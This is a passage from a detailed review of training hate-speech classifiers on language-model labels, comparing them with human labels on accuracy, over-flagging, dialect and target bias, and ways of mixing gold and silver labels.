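The choice of comments may have exaggerated the difference too. The team aimed for a sample of 5,000 comments, 40% of which GPT had labeled anti-immigrant. The single-question labels mark exactly 40.0% of the sample as anti-immigrant and the two-question labels 28.1%, so the team apparently used the single-question labels to choose the sample. That would have added extra comments that the single question had flagged, including its false alarms, and lowered its measured agreement with people.

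### How the result changed between versions

The first version of the paper reached a less favourable conclusion. GPT answered the single question while the crowdworkers answered two. The classifiers trained on GPT's labels only matched those trained on human labels, at about a seventh of the cost, and they flagged far too much. With german-bert, they averaged 243 false alarms and 21 misses, compared with 124 and 87 for those trained on human labels.

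A later version gave GPT the two questions. Student models trained on GPT's labels scored between 0.787 and 0.790 on all four encoders, five to six points higher than those trained on human labels.

Both versions trained on all 25,974 comments, including the 1,200 gold comments with GPT's labels. A classifier that memorizes those labels will reproduce them in the test. If GPT flagged the same share of the gold comments as of the 5,000, its own labels would have a macro-F1 of about 0.79, the same as all four students. Hakimi and colleagues keep the gold comments out of training in the current version, and the average lead has fallen to 1.9 points.

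This correction probably also explains much of the drop in over-flagging. Student classifiers trained on the single-question labels now produce about three or four false alarms per miss, down from twelve. The current version also tunes each classifier's cut-off on gold comments, which may have helped.

The first version reported that GPT labelled 82% of comments about Islam as anti-immigrant, while people labelled 9% that way. This comparison has also been removed. The 9% seems to come from dividing the number of comments people flagged by all comments on the topic, including those no person had read. Of the 38 comments that people did label, they flagged 66%, and GPT flagged 87% with the single question.

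### Errors that the better prompt did not remove

The models still flagged comments on border control as anti-immigrant much more often than the crowdworkers did. The crowdworkers flagged 33% of the 51 such comments they labelled. GPT flagged 78% with one question and 82% with two, while Qwen flagged 88% with reasoning and 96% without.

The guidelines are probably part of the reason. The full wording of the second question includes calls for stricter borders among the signs of a negative portrayal. A model that applies this wording literally will flag "wann kommen die Grenzkontrollen?" ("when are the border controls coming?"), although the crowdworkers did not. The expert also distinguished a restrictive position from contempt for migrants. A team that wants its silver labels to reflect this distinction should delete the phrase about borders or add an exception.

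The classifiers trained on machine labels reproduced the labeling models' errors on border-control comments. These comments made up about 1% of the test set, but their share of false alarms was 5.1 times as large with GPT's labels and 4.1 times with Qwen's, compared with 2.4 times with human labels. These figures rest on only about 11 test comments, and removing those comments changes macro-F1 by no more than 0.004. The same errors would produce more false alarms on a platform in a week when border policy dominated the news.

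A silver set can contain a plausible share of hostile comments and still have many wrong labels. With the two-question prompt, GPT flagged 63% of the 38 comments on Islam, close to the crowdworkers' 66%, but agreed with them on only half of the comments. With the single question, it flagged too many comments but agreed with the crowdworkers on 68%. One possible cause of the lower agreement is that comments such as "muslim free bitte" ("Muslim-free please") attack a religious group without mentioning immigration, so a strict reader can answer no to the first question.

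The ratio of false alarms to misses depended on which model did the labelling. Students trained on GPT's two-question labels made 1.9 to 2.4 false alarms per miss, similar to the 1.9 to 2.7 for students trained on human labels. Students trained on Qwen's labels made 2.8 to 3.4.

### What confident errors do to a review queue

Platforms often act automatically on a classifier's confident decisions and send the doubtful ones to people. This works only if the classifier is usually unsure when it is wrong. Hakimi and colleagues measured the share of errors that each student made with more than 90% confidence:

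| Training labels | Errors made with over 90% confidence |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 2–14% |
| GPT-5.2, two questions | 11–30% |
| Qwen3.5, two questions | 21–39% |

Suppose moderators review every decision the classifier makes with 90% confidence or less. Across the four encoders, they would see 86 to 98 of every 100 errors if the classifier was trained on human labels, 70 to 89 if it was trained on GPT's labels, and 61 to 79 if it was trained on Qwen's. The remaining errors would take effect without anyone reading the comment.

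Hakimi and colleagues attribute the extra confidence to the machine labels, but the classifiers trained on them also had about six and a half times as many examples, and more data tends to make a classifier more confident. The human labels may also have lowered confidence. When six people with different thresholds label similar comments, a classifier learns to give such comments intermediate probabilities. A single language model labels similar comments more consistently, even where its labels are wrong.

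With a fixed 90% cut-off, a student that is more confident about everything sends moderators fewer correct decisions as well as fewer errors, so they have less to review. A platform should decide how many comments its moderators can read, send them that many of the least confident decisions from each classifier, and compare how many errors they catch.

### Active learning added little

The study also tested whether classifiers could learn more from a small number of labels if the comments were carefully selected. Each classifier started with 30 labelled comments and selected 50 more in each of ten rounds, for a total of 530. The main strategy, entropy sampling, selects the comments whose predicted probability is closest to 50%.

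With human labels, entropy sampling finished 0.2 to 2.6 points ahead of random selection. With GPT's labels, it beat random selection on two encoders, tied on one and did worse on one, and the three other strategies were no more reliable over the full course of training. According to the paper, 530 human labels cost $44, more than GPT's labels for the entire pool. Classifiers trained on those 530 labels scored 0.703 to 0.714.

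Active learning had less room to improve on random sampling here because the pool was already filtered, so a random sample contained plenty of hostile and borderline comments. In an unfiltered stream, most randomly drawn comments would be harmless, and active learning would help more.

The filtering also limits what the main result means for everyday use. GPT labeled 5,651 comments in the pool anti-immigrant, about 2% of the original 277,902, but 21.7% of the gold set is anti-immigrant. On unfiltered comments, the student classifiers would probably raise more false alarms for every hostile comment they caught. The team checked 500 of the comments that Llama had discarded and found none about immigration, but relied on GPT for that check. All the tests also cover only one kind of hostility, in German, on one platform.

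### The opposite result from weaker labellers

In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith trained RoBERTa on up to 5,000 texts for each of four tasks. The labels came from people or from two small Qwen2.5 models from 2024, whose prompts each included three labelled examples. The table shows macro-F1 averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Human labels | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion |
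|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 93.8 | 93.3 | 92.9 |
| Products, four categories | 96.2 | 66.6 | 92.9 |
| Party manifestos: past, present or future | 79.4 | 41.9 | 60.6 |
| Tweets: hateful, offensive or neither | 75.2 | 65.2 | 56.5 |

The machine labels were nearly as good as human labels for film reviews and much worse for manifestos and tweets. The losses were concentrated in rare classes. With the larger labeller, accuracy on tweets fell by about seven points, from 91.1% to 83.9%, while macro-F1 fell by almost 19. Lu and Smith read the errors and found that both the labelling model and the classifier trained on its labels did consistently badly on the rare classes.

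The students were also less stable from run to run. With human labels, RoBERTa gave 88.5% of the test tweets the same label in all five runs. This fell to 77.5% with the 7-billion model's labels and 47.4% with the 3-billion model's. A platform that retrained such a classifier could see many decisions change without a reason it could give users. But some of the stability figures are doubtful. On the manifestos, the 3-billion model's labels produced exactly the same accuracy in all five runs, even though half of the predictions changed.

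Lu and Smith have less evidence that classifiers trained on machine labels stop improving early. Their own experiments use at most 5,000 texts, and for larger sets they reproduce a graph from another paper.

Of the two remedies described in the last section, replacing the labels Qwen was least certain about closed only 26% of the gap in macro-F1 on tweets and 10% on manifestos. Replacing the labels that changed when the prompt's examples changed closed 94% and 92%. The paper's summary, that the remedies recover 60–75% of the gap, does not match the results on either task. The first remedy also made the tweet classifier less stable, with only 56.2% of its predictions staying the same across runs. The second left that share unchanged at 77.2%.

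### Why the two studies disagree

The labelling models are the most obvious difference. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-122B are far stronger than a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024. But size alone doesn't explain the results, because on tweets the classifier trained on the 7-billion model's labels did worse than the one trained on the 3-billion model's.

The instructions also differed. Lu and Smith gave the model the names of the three classes without defining them, so the prompt didn't specify where "offensive" ends and "hate speech" begins. The TikTok prompt contained the crowdworkers' full guidelines. But different prompts changed the TikTok students' scores by at most five points, so the missing definitions alone are unlikely to explain a 19-point loss.

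The tweet task was also harder for any labeller. It had three classes, two of which people often confuse, and most of the tweets were offensive but not hateful. With at most 5,000 training tweets, a labeller that misjudged the rare hateful ones left the student few correct examples of them. The TikTok task had only two classes, and its smaller class had many more comments than the tweet task had hateful tweets. Its training procedure also gave extra weight to the rarer class, whereas Lu and Smith used the same standard settings for all their tasks.

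The way the human labels were collected favoured human labels in Lu and Smith's tweet study and machine labels in the TikTok study. The tweet study's training and test labels came from the same crowdsourcing effort, so a classifier that picked up the labelling habits in the training data scored better on the test. In the TikTok study, the classifiers trained on human labels learned from one person's label for each comment but were tested against a majority vote.

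Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so the cause of the disagreement is unsettled. I think the labelling model and the rare class are the most likely explanations.

Tests elsewhere suggest that classifiers usually score a few points higher with human labels than with machine labels when the training sets are the same size. On children's messages, BERT lost 3.5 points of macro-F1 when Llama 3.3 replaced the experts as labeller (see the section on synthetic posts). *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) compared the two kinds of label on 1,497 tweets each, and all four encoders scored 2.9 to 3.3 points of F1 higher with human labels. Using 11,451 machine labels narrowed the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. Choosing a labelling model and labelling those tweets cost less than $0.70, so a team without money for annotators may accept the lower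 score.

The result can also vary by dataset. When Dang and colleagues trained the small Llama 3.2 on labels chosen by a vote of their four models, it beat the version trained on human labels on four of six test sets, by 1.6 to 8.4 points. On a set of sexist posts, it lost by 8.9 points. The average over such sets is a poor predictor of how silver labels will do on one particular kind of hate.

The number of human labels available also matters. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026), a study of claims in scientific papers, an encoder trained on a small gold set reached an F1 of 0.812, while one trained on the majority vote of three language models reached 0.877. Encoders trained on a single model's labels reproduced that model's balance of precision and recall. The one trained on Gemma's labels found 95% of the claims with a precision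 of 0.78, while the one trained on Qwen's found only 71% with a precision of 0.95.

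## Which speakers and targets bear the errors?

A classifier can have a good average score while one group bears far more than its share of the mistakes. The group may be speakers, such as people who write in a particular dialect, or targets, such as women or Muslims. False alarms mainly harm speakers, whose harmless posts a platform may remove, while missed hate mainly harms targets.

### Error rates by group

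A group's false positive rate is the share of its harmless posts that the classifier flags. Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmless posts, 100 of them in African American English (AAE), a dialect that many Black Americans use and that has its own consistent grammar.

| | Standard American English | AAE | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 18 | 20 | 38 |
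| False positive rate | 2% | 20% | 3.8% |

The classifier wrongly flags only 3.8% of harmless posts overall, but it is ten times as likely to flag a harmless post in AAE as one in Standard American English. A second classifier that wrongly flagged 4% of harmless posts in both dialects would have a slightly higher overall rate but would wrongly flag far fewer posts in AAE.

For targets, the matching figure is the false negative rate, the share of hateful posts about a group that the classifier misses. *PersonaHate* (2026) gives results by target for Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier from Meta, on 7,838 machine-written posts. Llama Guard 3's overall F1 was 85.5%. The false negative rates below are 100% minus its recall.

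| Target | Hateful posts missed | Flagged posts that were harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 14.9% | 5.3% |
| Origin | 17.3% | 6.6% |
| Disability | 18.8% | 10.6% |
| Race | 20.5% | 12.3% |
| Gender | 22.7% | 7.6% |
| Sexuality | 27.0% | 15.6% |

Llama Guard 3 missed nearly twice as much hate about sexuality as about religion. Posts about sexuality also had the highest share of false alarms, so a classifier can fail the same group in both ways. The last column is harder to compare across groups because it also depends on how many of each group's posts were hateful.

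Other detectors raise many more false alarms about gay people. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about them and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including one that began "Gay people are awesome".

### Dialect bias in human labels

Researchers found this kind of bias in hate-speech data well before language models did the labelling. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two sets of crowd-labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely workers were to label it offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in the smaller set) or abusive (0.35 in the larger).

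Classifiers trained on these labels were biased too. The one trained on the smaller set was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on tweets in "White-aligned" English (87.5%), yet it wrongly called 46.3% of the non-offensive AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9.0% of the White-aligned ones. Its accuracy on AAE tweets was still high because crowd workers had labelled nearly all of those in the test data offensive. The two AAE figures imply that at most about 12% had another label, so errors on those tweets had little effect on accuracy.

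The true error rate may be higher than 46.3%, because the test counted the classifier's answer as correct if it agreed with a crowd worker who had wrongly called a harmless AAE tweet offensive.

The classifier trained on the larger set had a similar bias. It wrongly labelled 26.0% of non-abusive AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of non-abusive White-aligned tweets. It also failed to flag 30.5% of the White-aligned tweets that people had labelled abusive, hateful or spam, compared with 4.2% of such AAE tweets.

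The dialect estimates may exaggerate the gap, because they rely partly on words like "ass" that annotators also find offensive. Sap and colleagues therefore ran the classifiers on tweets by people who had reported their own race. The classifier trained on the smaller set still labeled tweets by African Americans as offensive about 1.5 times as often as tweets by White users. This comparison assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average, an assumption Sap and colleagues acknowledge they did not test.

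Annotators' beliefs probably contribute to the bias. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, describes research in which annotators who scored higher on a measure of racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black language and more in AAE. Labels from such annotators would harm Black users by missing hate against them and flagging their harmless posts.

### Stereotypes about the target

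In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) looked for stereotypes in individual annotators, the combined labels and the trained classifier.

In the first study, 857 American adults rated eight social groups on warmth and competence, then labelled 56 disputed posts about those groups. They gave slightly more "hate" labels to posts about groups they considered competent, about 3% more for each extra point on an eight-point scale, and disagreed less about those posts. Warmth made no clear difference.

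The second study used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, labelled by 18 trained annotators. This time the team measured stereotypes by how closely each group's name was associated with words for warmth and competence in ordinary text. Annotators again agreed more about groups stereotyped as competent, but their majority votes marked posts about those groups as hateful less often. The annotators' training may explain the reversal, or Gab's users may attack the other groups more.

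In the third study, the team trained three types of classifier on the Gab labels, 100 times each. All three wrongly flagged posts as hateful more often when the posts mentioned groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent. Missed hate followed no consistent pattern. BERT and an SVM missed more hate when the group was stereotyped as incompetent, while RoBERTa missed less.

The third study doesn't prove that the annotators' stereotypes caused the false alarms. Even with correct labels, a classifier can learn to associate a name with hate if it appears mostly in hateful posts, which is the problem ToxiGen was built to correct. BERT and RoBERTa could also have picked up stereotypes from their pretraining text. The SVM, however, learned only from word frequencies in the Gab posts, so at least some of the bias must come from the posts or their labels.

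### Dialect bias in machine labels

Replacing crowd workers with a language model does not remove the dialect bias. In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng (2025) labeled seven hate-speech datasets with models including GPT-4 and Llama 3. They trained classifiers on each set of labels, then ran them on tweets in African American English and Standard American English.

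The classifiers put AAE tweets into classes such as "hate", "offensive", "abuse" and "racism" more often than Standard American English tweets. That alone could reflect a real difference between the two samples, but the classifiers also had a higher false positive rate on AAE, meaning they wrongly flagged a larger share of the harmless tweets. As with the Ruritanian posts, the classifiers had learned to make errors on a recognisable kind of text.

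Okpala and Cheng also tried telling the labelling model about dialect in the prompt. This made the problem worse by raising the share of AAE tweets in the negative classes.

Telling people about dialect had the opposite effect in an experiment by Sap and colleagues, in which five crowd workers labelled each of 1,351 tweets. Without dialect information, workers answered that a tweet in African American English (AAE) could offend someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when they were told the dialect and 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race. The workers may have judged the tweets more accurately, or they may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. For a language model, mentioning AAE may instead evoke the stereotypes that the prompt was meant to counter, though nobody has shown this.

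Models newer than GPT-4 and Llama 3 have a similar bias. For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Petter Törnberg wrote 20 short messages in both dialects, with the same content in each version. Between January and March 2026, he gave them to 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Eighteen of the models labeled the AAE versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was about nine percentage points. All 19 labeled the AAE versions angry more often.

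The content was the same, so this gap can't come from differences in what the two groups of speakers write. But 20 invented messages don't show how large the gap would be on real posts.

### Hate that current models miss

The best recent evidence on targets comes from *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026), which filled each of 421 HateCheck sentence templates, 325 of them hateful, with the names of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Only the name changed, so a model with a consistent definition of hate speech should give all seven versions the same label.

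Four inexpensive models labelled the sentences in September 2026. "Extra misses" are a model's miss rate for hate against women minus its miss rate for the same sentences about the other six groups, in percentage points.

| Model | Balanced accuracy on HateCheck | Extra misses for women |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 4.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 1.6 |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 8.3 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | no clear gap |

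A team that chooses its labeller by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of hateful and harmless posts labelled correctly, could miss more hate against one group. The model with the lowest balanced accuracy had no clear gap for women. Hy4 missed 32 hateful sentences about women, or about 10%, compared with an average of about 1.5% for the other groups. Its miss rate was also 2.9 points higher for hate against immigrants.

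The models' explanations suggest how the mistake arises. When the template "I really can't stand [group] like you" was filled with women, Hy4's explanation described the sentence as personal dislike of one individual. When it was filled with other groups, the explanation usually described an attack on a protected group. This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 failed to flag the version about women but flagged at least one other. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached the label, but the labels differ in the same way.

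For false alarms, though, most of the differences between groups disappeared when the sentences were the same. Those differences came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck tests for only some of the groups. In real use, those false alarms would affect group members who use such words among themselves.

HateCheck's sentences are short and artificial, and Wang and Song didn't train classifiers on the labels. But a classifier trained on Hy4's labels would learn from many insults to women marked "not hateful", which is the same kind of systematic error as marking harmless text hateful because of its dialect.

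Differences between targets also appear in other models. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3 and found that ROC AUC differed by 0.12 between the targets with the highest and lowest scores. Averaged over all targets, the 32-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 differed by only 0.08.

### Are machine labels more biased than human ones?

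Biased machine labels may still be no worse than the human labels they replace, and few studies measure both.

The largest comparison is *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, by Tommaso Giorgi and colleagues. It uses 135,556 labels that 8,472 American crowd workers gave to posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. The team paired each annotator trait with each target trait, for example "atheist" with "visually impaired", and checked whether annotators with the first trait labelled posts about the second differently from other annotators.

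The difference was significant for 900 of the 1,950 pairs (46%). Atheists and young adults, for instance, saw less hate against people with impaired sight or hearing than other annotators did, while transgender women saw more hate against gay, lesbian and bisexual people. Annotators in general tended to label posts about disability and sexual orientation as hate more often, and posts about migrant workers and transgender people less often.

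The team then had Solar, an open model with 10.7 billion parameters, relabel every post while playing the part of the person who had labelled it. Only 65 pairs (3%) differed significantly in Solar's labels. For the 36 pairs where the human labels and Solar's labels both showed a difference, the size and direction of Solar's differences were almost unrelated to those of the human ones.

Giorgi and colleagues measured how much labels changed with the annotator's identity, not how often they were wrong, so their result doesn't show that Solar's labels were fairer. If Solar had missed most of the hate against migrants in every role, its labels would have agreed across roles and the measure would have shown no bias. Using Solar instead of a crowd replaces many biases with one, which may be better or worse for a particular group.

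*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), a study of emotions in tweets, comes closer to measuring error. It compared models' emotion labels with those of Black and non-Black annotators, and took the labels of AAE speakers' own community as correct. GPT-4o-mini missed joy about four times as often in tweets with many AAE features as in others. On joy, anger and disgust, the models agreed less with members of the community than with annotators outside it. If the same holds for hate, replacing outside annotators with a model would change little, because the model would repeat their misreadings of AAE.

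In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, false alarms were more concentrated in comments about border policy with machine labels than with human labels, but those comments are grouped by topic, not by speaker or target. Together, these studies don't establish whether machine or human labels are more biased. To test this directly, researchers could train the same classifier separately on machine and human labels for the same posts, then compare false alarms and misses for each group.

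### What happens when the prompt changes

Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy, but the results are poor. Mentioning dialect backfired, as described above. Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The gap for women remained, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, and one model missed more hate against immigrants, whom the definition doesn't mention.

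A model can also be asked to answer as a member of the targeted group. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) tested this for six minority groups. With a short description of the identity, models playing a member generally caught more hate than models playing an outsider, but they also flagged more harmless posts. A team could make much the same trade by lowering the classifier's threshold. Richer descriptions improved most of the results.

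In *Investigating Annotator Bias in Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection*, Das, Zhang and colleagues (2024) assigned identities based on gender, race, religion and disability to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Switching an identity, for example from "Black" to "not Black", changed between 1.7% and 12.4% of the labels, depending on the model, identity and dataset. The table shows Llama 3.1's accuracy on 3,003 tweets that three graduate students had labelled.

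| Identity in the prompt | With the identity | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental disability | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Female | 78.4% | 76.1% |
| Asian | 68.6% | 70.5% |
| Black | 65.5% | 68.5% |
| Muslim | 55.2% | 54.8% |

In Das and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 did about equally badly when prompted as "Muslim" and "not Muslim", and about equally well when prompted as having or not having a mental disability. The subject mentioned in the prompt seems to have mattered more than the identity, although Das and colleagues suggest that choosing the right identity can reduce bias. Since 69.1% of the tweets were hateful, always answering "hateful" would have beaten both Muslim prompts. They also don't report errors by the target of the tweet, so their results can't show whether any identity protected a particular group.

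### Better labels and different training

A more dependable approach is to collect enough gold labels for each dialect and target, where possible from annotators who belong to the group. They can tell a reclaimed slur or a friendly insult from an attack more easily than outsiders, though they also disagree with one another. A random gold sample may contain only a handful of AAE posts or attacks on disabled people, and Törnberg warns that the usual check against a small gold sample is unlikely to reveal these biases.

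Matched pairs are a useful addition because they need very few human labels. A team can write the same sentence in two dialects, or about two groups, and check whether the model labels the two versions differently. A person still has to check that the versions mean the same thing, and matched pairs can't reveal an error that the model makes on both.

Reweighting changes how much each post counts in training. If harmless AAE posts are rare in the training set, giving them more weight can teach the student that the dialect is not a sign of hate. This works only if those posts are labelled correctly. In the earlier example, the teacher labelled 450 of 500 harmless posts about Ruritanians hateful, so giving all 500 more weight would strengthen the error. Adding weight only to gold posts about the group would be safer.

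Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used adversarial training. One part of the network is trained to detect toxic posts, while another is trained to predict the dialect from the same internal representation of the text. Training adjusts that representation to keep information that helps detect toxicity and remove information that reveals dialect. This substantially reduced false positives on African American English, with little loss of performance.

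That small loss may not be real, since a classifier that treats both dialects alike will score worse against human labels that favour one of them. The method suits dialect because a post's dialect shouldn't affect whether it counts as hateful. It is riskier for targets, because a classifier has to identify the group a post attacks to determine whether that group is protected.

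## How should expert and machine labels be combined?

A team with a few hundred gold labels and thousands of silver ones can train a classifier on both in three main ways:

- **Pool them.** All the posts go into one training set. Where a post has both labels, the gold one replaces the silver one.
- **Silver first, gold last.** The classifier trains on the silver posts, then continues on the gold posts alone.
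- **Weight silver lower.** The classifier trains on everything together, but the training penalty counts less for a silver post than for a gold one.

With any of the three methods, the team can also choose which posts the experts label, such as those the machine most likely mislabeled.

### The trouble with pooling

Pooling is the simplest option, but the silver labels can outweigh the gold ones. If a team adds 500 gold posts to 20,000 silver ones, the gold posts make up only 2.4% of the training set. A few gold posts about Ruritanians will not offset hundreds that the teacher has mislabelled.

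*LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* pooled 1,497 gold tweets with 11,451 labelled by Llama 3.3, a 2024 model. Compared with training on the gold tweets alone, pooling lowered F1 on three of four encoders, by 0.2 to 2.3 points, and raised it by 0.4 on the fourth. Silver labels could add little to the gold labels, which were unusually clean because two experts read every tweet and the team dropped any on which the experts disagreed.

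Adding gold labels to a silver set can also lower a classifier's score. When Dang and colleagues trained the small Llama 3.2 on silver labels from their learned combination of four models, its macro-F1 on German was 64.4. Adding the gold sets lowered it to 57.8 but raised the English score from 67.3 to 75.4. The gold sets came from different projects with different guidelines, which may be part of the reason, since labels made under another definition of hate can be wrong for the task at hand.

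Giving silver labels less weight reduces the imbalance. In their self-training study, Leite and colleagues gave the gold and silver sets the same total weight. Doing this in the cybersecurity example would make each silver tweet count about 0.13 times as much as a gold one. But a uniform weight reduces the influence of correct silver labels as well as incorrect ones.

### Training on gold last

Many methods for learning from weak labels use some gold labels for validation, that is, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) asked whether those gold labels would be more useful as training data. They used eight English datasets, on tasks such as sorting news by topic and finding names in text. Most of the weak labels came from keyword lists and similar rules.

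All five methods tested did clearly better than the labeling rules when gold validation labels were available, but none did without them. About 30 validation examples per class were usually enough. Simply training on the same gold examples worked better still. On most of the classification tasks, it overtook COSINE, one of the best methods for weak labels, at 10 to 20 gold examples per class. COSINE stayed ahead only with about five per class.

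They then trained the models on both kinds of label, weak first and gold last. A plain version of this matched or beat more elaborate methods, including L2R, which learns a separate weight for every weakly labelled example by checking which ones improve the validation score. Training on gold last also beat pooling in most cases, sometimes by a wide margin, and it beat a variant in which every batch was half gold. Rosenthal and colleagues had also noticed with SOLID that the order of gold and silver matters.

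Gold examples that contradicted the weak labels helped most. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of gold examples whose weak label was already correct. Performance was best when that share was around 50% and fell substantially above 70%. A gold label that matches a rule's label may even strengthen the rule's bias. If every gold post about Ruritanians is hateful, the last round of training will not teach the classifier that the name is harmless.

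With 50 gold examples per class, though, the weak labels improved results by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets. This result may not carry over to hate speech. The combined rules were right for only 63% to 81% of examples on the four text-classification tasks, and a good language model should do better on many tasks. Fifty examples per class are also hard to collect when one class is as rare as hate.

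### Adapting a classifier to a new dataset

The closest test on hate speech is *Self-Train, Then Buy*, by Gal Shubeli, Dan Vilenchik and Tal Golan, from November 2026. The study adapted a classifier trained on an old dataset to a new one, using three in English:

- **Davidson**, tweets that people had labelled hateful, offensive or neither
- **HatEval**, tweets about women and immigrants
- **HateXplain**, posts from Twitter and Gab

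Each dataset served in turn as the old one and the new one, which gives six transfers. The student was BERT, already trained on the old dataset, and the teacher was the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, from 2024. The teacher estimated the probability that each post in the new dataset was hateful, using the average over ten differently worded prompts, each with one hateful and one harmless example. BERT then trained on the posts that the teacher rated at least 85% likely to be hateful or at least 85% likely to be harmless.

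For the mixed training sets, Shubeli and colleagues revealed human labels in batches of 200, up to 2,000. After each batch, they started again from the old BERT and trained it on the silver and gold posts together, using the gold label where a post had both. Despite the paper's title, this method pools the two sets, so the study does not test whether it is better to train on gold posts last.

The table shows ROC AUC on the new dataset. "Label-free" methods use no human labels from that dataset, and they include LLaMA's own scores.

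| Old → new dataset | BERT, unadapted | BERT with LLaMA's labels | LLaMA itself | Best mix, 2,000 gold labels | Gold labels needed to beat the best label-free method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson → HatEval | 0.704 | 0.771 | 0.799 | 0.871 | 400 |
| HateXplain → HatEval | 0.655 | 0.767 | 0.799 | 0.865 | 600 |
| Davidson → HateXplain | 0.690 | 0.849 | 0.877 | 0.903 | 800 |
| HatEval → HateXplain | 0.669 | 0.844 | 0.877 | 0.899 | 800 |
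| HatEval → Davidson | 0.703 | 0.967 | 0.945 | 0.972 | 200 |
| HateXplain → Davidson | 0.612 | 0.966 | 0.945 | 0.971 | 200 |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.861 | 0.874 | 0.914 | 200–800 |

LLaMA's labels raised BERT's average from 0.672 to 0.861, close to LLaMA's 0.874, whereas BERT's own confident labels lowered the average to 0.647. The gain therefore came from the information about hate in LLaMA's labels, not from extra training on the new posts.

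The very high scores on Davidson are for a much easier task than separating hate from other offensive language. About 70% of its "hateful" tweets are ones that most annotators called merely offensive and at least one called hateful. The harmless class contains only tweets that most annotators called neither offensive nor hateful.

Between 41% and 53% of the test posts in each dataset are hateful, so these results are also a poor guide to how many false alarms the classifiers would raise on an ordinary stream of posts.

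### How much are human labels worth once there are silver ones?

The next table gives average AUC over the six transfers when the posts for human labelling were chosen at random.

| Gold labels from the new dataset | Gold only | Gold and LLaMA's labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.672 | 0.861 | 0.189 |
| 200 | 0.765 | 0.865 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 0.852 | 0.882 | 0.030 |
| 2,000 | 0.891 | 0.899 | 0.008 |

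A classifier trained on 200 gold labels plus the silver set outperformed one trained on 1,000 gold labels alone. With 2,000 gold labels, the silver set added less than one point. Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern, but here the silver labels remained useful up to a much larger number of gold labels. This is presumably because LLaMA is a better labeller than a keyword list, and because hate is harder to learn from a few examples than a news story's topic.

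The human labels look less useful in the second column of scores. The first 200 raised the average by only 0.4 points over silver labels alone, to 0.865, which is still below LLaMA's 0.874. A team with 200 random labels would have gained more by using them to check the teacher than by training on them.

The quality of the silver labels mattered most when gold labels were scarce. With 200 gold labels, the average was 0.807 when LLaMA's silver labels were replaced with BERT's, filtered for agreement with LLaMA. With 2,000 gold labels, the gap between the two sets of silver labels had shrunk to 1.3 points, which puts the mix with BERT's labels slightly below gold alone.

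The 200 to 800 labels in the first table are a best case, because they show when at least one of the mixes first did better. With randomly chosen posts, it took 200 to 1,600 labels. The average of 0.914 is also too high, since Shubeli and colleagues picked the best of up to ten mixes for each transfer by its score on the test set, as they acknowledge. The best single way of choosing posts averaged 0.906.

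### Which posts should the experts read?

Two of the rules they tested show how differently a team can define a post on which the machine is likely to be wrong. Let *q* be the teacher's probability of hate and *p* the student's. The entropy of a probability,

h(*q*) = −*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*),

is 0 when the model is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.69 at *q* = 0.5. One rule picks the posts on which the teacher's entropy is highest. The other picks those on which teacher and student disagree most, measured by

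h((*p* + *q*)/2) − (h(*p*) + h(*q*))/2.

Suppose the teacher gives a Ruritanian train timetable a 95% chance of being hateful and the student gives it 20%. Their disagreement is high, at 0.33, but the teacher's entropy is only 0.20. For a sarcastic post that both models put at 50%, the disagreement is 0 and the teacher's entropy is 0.69. Selecting by entropy would send the experts the sarcastic post, while selecting by disagreement would send them the timetable.

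LLaMA was wrong about 39.7% of the posts chosen by disagreement, compared with 25.5% of randomly chosen ones. Yet the rule for choosing posts hardly changed the result. With 200 gold labels, the averages for the different rules were within one point of each other, whereas using silver labels raised the average by ten. With 2,000 gold labels, the averages ranged from 0.899 for random choice to 0.906 for disagreement.

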